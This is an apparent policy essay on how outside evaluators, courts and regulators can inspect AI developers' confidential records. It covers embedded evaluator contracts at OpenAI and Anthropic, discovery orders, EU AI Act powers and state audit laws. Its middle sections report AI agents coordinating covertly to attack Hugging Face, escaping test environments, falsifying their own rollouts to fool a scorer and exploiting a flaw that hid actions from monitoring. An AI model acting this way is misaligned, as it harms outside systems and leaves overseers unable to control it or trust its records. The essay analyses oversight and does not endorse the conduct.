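An employee is more likely than the organisation to be tempted to sell a secret, and a contract can make each evaluator personally liable. No evaluator could pay $200 million either, but the threat of bankruptcy and a ruined career is enough of a deterrent. But honest people might refuse the job if one mistake could ruin them, and those who accepted it might become timid about what they wrote. It would make more sense to hold individuals liable for deliberate leaks, and the organisation and its insurer liable for careless ones.

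Insurance helps mainly with compensation. If an evaluator with $20 million in the bank carried a $50 million policy, a developer could recover much more after a careless leak. But insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, and a policy that covers mistakes gives the evaluator slightly less reason to avoid them. An insurer might offset that effect by requiring better security before selling a policy.

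An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can be more useful than money if it comes early. A court could order an evaluator to return files, or perhaps stop a rival from using a stolen method, but it could do little once somebody had posted the weights online.

Evaluators probably worry most about losing access. METR's work depends on several companies letting it in, and a leak traced to its staff could end its access to all of them. This gives a developer some reason to trust METR regardless of how much money METR has. But it also gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, as METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, put it more bluntly, telling Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access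 "comes at a cost".

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strained these arrangements. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. They took no payment from OpenAI.

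Reuters reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received the fuller set of rollouts only on the last visit, so a strict two-day limit would have left them with incomplete records. OpenAI eventually gave them more than a thousand unredacted rollouts and unusually generous usage limits on its models for analysing the rollouts.

Even complete access could not guarantee that the records were accurate. Some agents had worked out how to falsify their own rollouts to fool the program that scored their task. In about 7% of the rollouts that the investigators evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsifications they saw were small, but no confidentiality term could have exposed them, and hashing the records would only have preserved the false entries.

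The agreed scope covered only seven questions, mostly about the week from 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat, and the company's own investigation. OpenAI's 37-page report and the investigators' 91-page one came out on the same day, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims, though a reader could easily have taken each report as confirming the other.

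OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. In return, the investigators put a statement at the top of their report, saying that OpenAI had removed nothing important that the text did not mention. If it had, they could have used the statement to warn readers that something was missing without revealing what it was.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They said that the edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The changes in emphasis are still the most worrying, because a report can include every important fact and make the worst ones easy to overlook. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for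 allowing an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators get.

The terms for the monitoring exercise that summer were stricter in one respect. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The exercise was more useful to OpenAI's engineers, who could use the full list of faults to improve security, than to outsiders who wanted to know how secure OpenAI was.

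### Promises in September

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised them "employee-like access". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, but said the two sides should agree on scope and access before any testing and that companies could protect sensitive information.

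Altman did not define employee-like access, and much of the later dispute was about what it meant. An ordinary employee can usually follow up a rumour, message a colleague in another team or search old discussions to find out why somebody made a decision. A visitor who can read only approved files can do none of this, even if the files are highly confidential.

In the same month, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. The two firms did not address the possible conflict of interest in their press releases. Accenture could lose business if Faculty's findings scared off customers, though that does not make the findings worthless.

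The evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the one-page Accord has nothing on how a review should work. A company could try to satisfy it with a few days of testing before a release or with evaluators who stay for a year.

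SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days. It cut back its plans and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed the shortfall because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to describe the conditions they worked under. Readers could then judge how much weight to put on the result.

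### Anthropic's terms with METR

The September promises were hard to turn into contracts. Reuters reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, but that by 8 October Anthropic seemed more flexible, at least with some evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work.

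On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are much closer to the September promises than anything OpenAI had offered by then.

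Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same sort of redactions as METR. There is a reasonable case for letting a new evaluator earn trust gradually, but Anthropic then decides when an evaluator can criticise it without permission, which could reward the friendliest ones.

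Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the model's design, such as how its layers fit together and pass information along). The first two exclusions are easy to defend, since they protect customers and the company's communications with its lawyers. The exclusion of architecture is harder to defend. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic considers architecture especially likely to leak. But some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, and an evaluator would want to know about such a design before relying on the model's written chain of thought.

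UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or negotiate what they may publish, and Anthropic did both. So far Anthropic does not seem to have used its position to delay METR, which published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research, within three weeks of the announcement.

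### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The dismissals matter for embedded evaluation because evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look.

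OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It cited a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no public details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

The Wall Street Journal describes an investigation into a suspected leak about the internal designs of OpenAI's models. Security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three August investigators. It reports that the inquiry began after a September article about Astra's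 design, which was said to make the model's reasoning less visible to humans.

The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and that he never shared the company's intellectual property. The researchers add in an open letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had been pressing OpenAI on safety, and they believe this was the real reason they were fired.

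The two accounts are partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to auditors could still break a rule about what to tell them or which app to use. The disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with a security-conscious person having an ordinary conversation, and the text that could settle the question is gone. The episode also suggests that expecting to trace a leak half the time may be optimistic.

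Whatever the truth, employees at OpenAI now have reason to be careful. Wang said she worried that they would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving its staff written rules on what they may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. The rules would also help evaluators, because employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less than they're allowed to.

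### OpenAI's agreements in November

The table summarises the terms of the four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November, as thezvi quotes them from OpenAI and the organisations.

| Organisation | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; six people for four months |
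| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix faults | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

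Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to verification, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, though it will publish some of what it learns. It also has unusual ties to the companies it might be asked to judge. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, relaying a report by The Information, says that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Transluce's engagement is short, but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with another of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then also see how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

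METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company.

Apollo Research's terms are the best documented. Its team of six has four months, or about 500 person-days, compared with the at most 18 person-days that the three August investigators spent at OpenAI. Its researchers can read code and datasets relevant to their questions and query intermediate checkpoints. They can also see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and whatever reasoning traces are available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That lets them look for rollouts in which the model deceived someone and earned a high score.

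OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically impractical, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo Research to redact material, including the evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to do either merely because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because a description of a faulty grader can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. To protect its findings, Apollo Research may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. It will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not answer.

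Under the most unusual term, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody turned off a monitor for a week in September. Apollo Research could look for a gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If the records were unclear, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's account.

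This rule is reasonable because employees can misremember or repeat gossip, and a company should have a chance to correct a false story before it is published. But OpenAI learns from a request for an attestation that somebody talked. It might easily guess who, because Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If any other employee gets in touch, Apollo Research has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with something awkward to report would be unwise to assume that talking to the embedded evaluators is confidential.

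### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that conversations with employees matter because "They tell you what you're missing." Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

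The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations and the work, but objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems to be the most serious gap. A developer can have a good policy and break it under commercial pressure, and an evaluator studying one training run might never notice. Anthropic's agreement with METR does cover the company's practices.

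OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the authorised list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Caution is reasonable for a company that has just investigated a suspected leak and has never hosted a team like this for months at a time. If OpenAI widens the terms after the first reports, the November agreements will look like a sensible trial, but offering the same terms again in 2027 would make the critics' case much stronger.

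The assessors evidently think the work is worth doing. Apollo Research called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure. Many critics do not dispute this. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, described METR's task as extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable start. A project can break a public promise and still find something important. Apollo Research could discover, without reading any Slack messages, that a grader had been rewarding deception.

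OpenAI also had to consider litigation. ITPro reports that California sued the company the week of the announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Since the state might demand an assessor's notes, OpenAI's lawyers have a reason to prefer narrow questions and carefully worded findings.

When OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord's standard is loose, and the company has probably met it. Altman's pledge was more demanding, but he made it on social media, and no contract with the evaluators obliged him to keep it. Their only real leverage was to refuse the terms, but then they would have learned nothing, and OpenAI could have looked for a less demanding evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power"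 and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this.

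## What can law add to a contract?

Law can do three things for an outside verifier that a private contract can't. It can force an unwilling developer to open its records, punish a leak with prison as well as damages, and protect a verifier who reports wrongdoing to the authorities. Courts and regulators already have considerable power to compel access, but the protection for verifiers has many more gaps.

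### Inspecting training data under a court order

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. If the documents contain trade secrets, the judge can issue a protective order, which sets out who may see them and how they may use them. The owner still has to show its secrets to an opponent, but the judge can hold anyone who breaks the order in contempt of court and fine or jail them.

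Copyright claimants have used discovery to gain access to OpenAI's training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed on terms for an inspection. Futurism reports that OpenAI had never let outsiders view this data. The authors' representatives would work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and leave their electronics outside. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that they had to show identification and sign a visitor's log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but could not copy any training data into their notes. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge then adopted the terms as an order.

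OpenAI could not keep all the data in that room. The court later ordered it to hand over a complete dataset called English Colang, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a review of such disputes by the law firm Debevoise. OpenAI had argued that a compromise limited to 20,000 words was reasonable and that a full copy would sit on a less secure system. The court told the two sides to write a stricter security protocol and let OpenAI keep details such as the dataset's size secret. Developers will still worry, because a judge can replace on-site inspection with a copy if the other side needs one.

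In a similar case in New York, the parties negotiated rules for inspecting OpenAI's source code and left training data to a separate agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) contains these terms:

- **Entry:** Only the authors' outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may see the code. They must give five business days' notice and name everyone who will attend.
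- **Devices:** The code is on a computer with no network connection. Visitors may not bring in phones, cameras or flash drives, but they can ask OpenAI to install analysis software.
- **Notes:** Visitors type notes on an offline computer and may not copy a line of code. They can take the notes away at the end of each day.
- **Printing:** They may print a reasonable amount, up to 50 consecutive pages. OpenAI can object to a request.
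- **Monitoring:** OpenAI may watch them only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying.

These terms are strict about paper but give visitors more privacy than the evaluators had at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when somebody accompanied them on site. They also let either side ask the judge to settle a dispute about what is secret. *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (Wang, 2025), a magistrate judge's order, concerns one such dispute, over OpenAI's use of a label that restricts documents to lawyers. An evaluator with only a contract can at best complain publicly about a redaction.

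The most serious known failure happened in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the New York Times and other newspapers. OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its own hardware) for searching the training data. On 14 November 2024, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) explains that OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders, so the lawyers could not use them to trace where the newspapers' articles had gone. The newspapers told the judge that they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. A verifier who works on the developer's machines should therefore keep a separate copy of their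 work, which the New York rules for source code allow.

Courts can also stop a developer from deleting records. In May 2025 the New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. It later told the company to draw two simple random samples from them, according to Midpage's *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*. The logs held customers' conversations rather than training records, but a court could use the same method for rollouts.

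The main limitation is that discovery covers only material relevant to the lawsuit's claims. The authors could search for their books, but a judge would have had no reason to let them look for graders that rewarded deception. A case about safety, such as California's suit over the Hugging Face attack, could give access to more useful records, but the harm has usually happened by the time such a case is filed.

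### Prison as well as damages

A penalty in a contract can't deter someone who has no money to pay it, but the threat of prison can. Under American law, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain carries up to ten years in federal prison, and stealing one for a foreign government carries up to fifteen. Under a separate statute, federal officials who reveal companies' secrets without authority face up to a year in prison and mandatory dismissal.

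These laws probably deter an individual evaluator better than any damages clause, but prison, like any penalty, comes after the leak. Prosecutors also have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier if somebody copied a file than if they memorised a training method and described it to someone.

Careless leaks are mostly a matter for civil law. This seems right, since few people would agree to inspect a developer's records if they could go to prison for losing a notebook.

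### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this work. Article 91, as given in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance.

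The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, "including source code". The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the European Commission ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the developer can't work out what they suspect. These powers are considerably stronger than anything OpenAI gave its evaluators in November 2026. On paper, they also go further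 than Anthropic's agreement with METR, which excludes the model's architecture.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses access, gives misleading answers or breaks its other duties under the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act also lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market.

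In return, the Commission has to protect what it learns. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the duty, which covers trade secrets and source code and applies to anyone involved in enforcing the Act. Officials may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts accept the same duty of secrecy and must have proper security. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain it. Whether a leak is also a crime depends on national law.

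Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because "strictly necessary" is undefined and a company can often block access just by claiming trade secrecy. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its claim for each document and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. But a company could still argue at the start that the Commission does not need the document.

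Suitable experts may be hard to find. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both signed agreements with developers in late 2026. The rule does not automatically disqualify them, but people with the most experience of examining these companies will often have ties to them that raise doubts about their independence.

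### How the Commission has used these powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, though it dates the requests to 29 August.

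On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many test-escape incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report cannot bring out incidents that a company has not noticed itself.

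On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. It was therefore still relying on what the companies chose to tell it, although it could now impose a large fine for a false answer.

The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the escapes happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* relays a Euronews report in which a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Specialists cited in the article doubted that the Act covered these incidents. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which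 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise from development as well as from use. If the exemption applies, the Commission might have no right to examine a model until its release, too late to catch a problem during training.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois, registered auditors in California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

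The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, entitles an auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" to check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and the bill's other requirements. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

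The Illinois bill requires the developer to publish the auditor's report within 30 days, but lets it redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted report, and the bill gives them no clear right to see the original. The bill is much weaker than the EU's rules here, because nobody in government can easily check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or just hides something embarrassing.

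The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, so a critical audit report might hurt a developer more than the fine.

California has taken almost the opposite approach, regulating AI auditors without itself requiring developers to hire one. Under a law of September 2026, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will set up a public registry of auditors by 2029, and only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors may not seek a job with a developer while auditing it, and must refuse the work if a financial, business or employment relationship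 would be likely to impair their judgement. The official summary lists no duty of secrecy, which would leave that to contracts and trade-secret law.

California's independence rule is broader than the one in Illinois. Accenture evaluates Anthropic and also has a deal to promote its tools. That deal might not count as a financial interest under the Illinois bill, but it is clearly a business relationship, which California's rule covers. The two laws would work better together, because audits would be compulsory and only registered auditors could carry them out.

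### What financial auditing gets right and wrong

Financial auditors have examined companies' confidential records for more than a century. In the United States, state boards license individual accountants, and a firm that audits listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud. The board inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or stop them from auditing listed companies.

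Accountants must keep clients' information confidential unless the client agrees to its release or the law requires it. One legal exception would be very useful for AI. If an auditor of a listed company finds a probable illegal act, it must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act is serious and the company does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board does not, the auditor must inform the SEC itself, and nobody can bring a private lawsuit against it over the contents of that report. No such procedure applies to AI evaluators in 2026.

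The auditing profession's main weakness is that the client pays the auditor. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so a strict audit could have lost the firm a great deal of business. The 2002 reforms left the client paying, but they banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and gave the choice of auditor to directors who are independent of management.

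The best evidence that payment distorts judgement comes from pollution auditing. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that some of their readings would be re-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. But a regulator could easily copy all the changes for AI by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the evaluators itself, which neither Illinois nor California does.

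Licensing does not guarantee good work either. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in nearly half of the audits examined, even though accountants have detailed standards for what counts as enough. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The Illinois bill requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but as of 2026 nobody has agreed what those are for a reinforcement learning run.

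### When the verifier finds wrongdoing

Suppose an evaluator working inside a company reads rollouts in which a model attacked an outside system, then learns that the company told the regulator no such incident occurred. The non-disclosure agreement forbids the evaluator from revealing what the rollouts contain.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the evaluator could still take the evidence to a government official or a lawyer. The Act protects anyone, employee or outsider, who discloses a trade secret to them in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law, and many of the problems an AI evaluator might find break no law. The protection covers only trade-secret claims, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract, although American courts are often reluctant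 to enforce a promise to conceal a crime.

European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 has an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the public interest. This covers wrongdoing that is legal and disclosures to people who are not officials. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. An American evaluator might have trouble relying on any of this in the United States.

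State laws mainly protect people other than outside auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois strengthened internal reporting for whistleblowers, but the bill defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. An auditor who works for another firm does not obviously qualify. California's law forbids an auditing firm from silencing or punishing employees who blow the whistle, but it does not help the firm if the developer never hires it again.

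Financial regulation partly addresses the risk that a company will drop its auditor for being critical. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the former auditor writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI developers would be cheap and would make it more embarrassing to drop a critical evaluator.

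### Regulators leak too

A regulator that collects secrets from several developers becomes an attractive target for hackers. In 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and stole confidential documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In 2016 hackers got into the SEC's filing system and read companies' results before publication, and traders used the results to make at least $4 million. Both agencies had strict legal duties of confidentiality, but these did not prevent the breaches.

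A regulator's staff can also leak its inspection plans. In the 2010s the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the oversight board was about to inspect, from current and former board staff. KPMG could then improve its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. An AI developer that learned in advance which segments of training a regulator would re-run could do the same with its training records. If the regulator drew the segments at random after the developer had committed to its records, there would be no list to leak beforehand.

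A regulator can greatly reduce the risk of theft by examining the weights on the developer's premises and taking away only the results. The Illinois bill and the Commission's rules both allow this. But a legal right of access does not show whether the developer's machine ran the check.

### A right to the model may not include its history

Article 92 gives the Commission the power to access "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The 2026 regulation lists weights, source code and hosting computers, but does not name training data, rollouts or mid-run checkpoints. A developer could argue that these are records about the model rather than parts of it.

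To check a claim that graders never saw a model's chain of thought, the Commission could read the code that assembles the graders' inputs, because the regulation covers source code. It would also need the saved inputs to catch accidental exposure. It could ask for them as "additional information" under Article 91, or rely on its right to the same access as employees, who can presumably open those files. Both arguments seem reasonable, but no court has tested either. The documentation the Act already requires is less useful here because it describes the training process and the data but doesn't include the records themselves.

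In Illinois, what the law adds depends on what the developer has promised. An auditor could reasonably demand evidence if the developer's safety framework states that graders never see the chain of thought, but would have much less to check if it states only that the company takes care to preserve honest reasoning. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks.

Neither right is much use if the developer has deleted the files. The Illinois bill requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the audit provisions set no retention period for checkpoints, grader inputs or the order of the training data. Legislators could fix this by listing the parts of the training transcript that a developer must keep and requiring it to commit to them with hashes during the run.

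## Can the check run on a sealed computer that both sides trust?

A regulator with a legal right to test the weights may still not know whether the developer's machine ran the test. One answer is a sealed computer, which takes in the secret files, runs the check and releases only the result. Researchers have run simple tests of a small model this way, on hardware whose maker both sides would have to trust. By 2026, no public trial had re-run the training of a leading model on a sealed computer, or used a sealed computer that two rival governments would accept.

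### How a trusted cluster would work

A trusted cluster is an isolated set of AI chips that both sides trust to run the check and reveal only its result. Shavit describes one in an appendix to his proposal for monitoring training. He wanted the verifier to be able to check a training transcript without ever seeing the settings, data or weights. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the settings, the checkpoints and the training data, along with the fingerprints of the weights that its chips saved during training. It may also have to reveal a few figures, such as how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the verifier can decide where to look.
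2. The verifier chooses which segments to re-run and which samples of data to examine. So far it has seen only hashes.
3. The verifier sends the chosen hashes to the cluster, and the developer loads the files themselves.
4. The cluster confirms that each file matches its hash.
5. The cluster re-runs each segment and checks that the resulting weights are close enough to those the chips recorded.
6. It tests whether the run followed the agreed rules, for example by searching the sampled data or giving the final model a set of questions.
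7. It reports a pass or a fail. A fail leads to an investigation.

Shavit suggests that a neutral third party could run the cluster, or that the developer and the verifier could oversee it together. He also thinks a separate cluster for each type of AI chip may help avoid compatibility problems.

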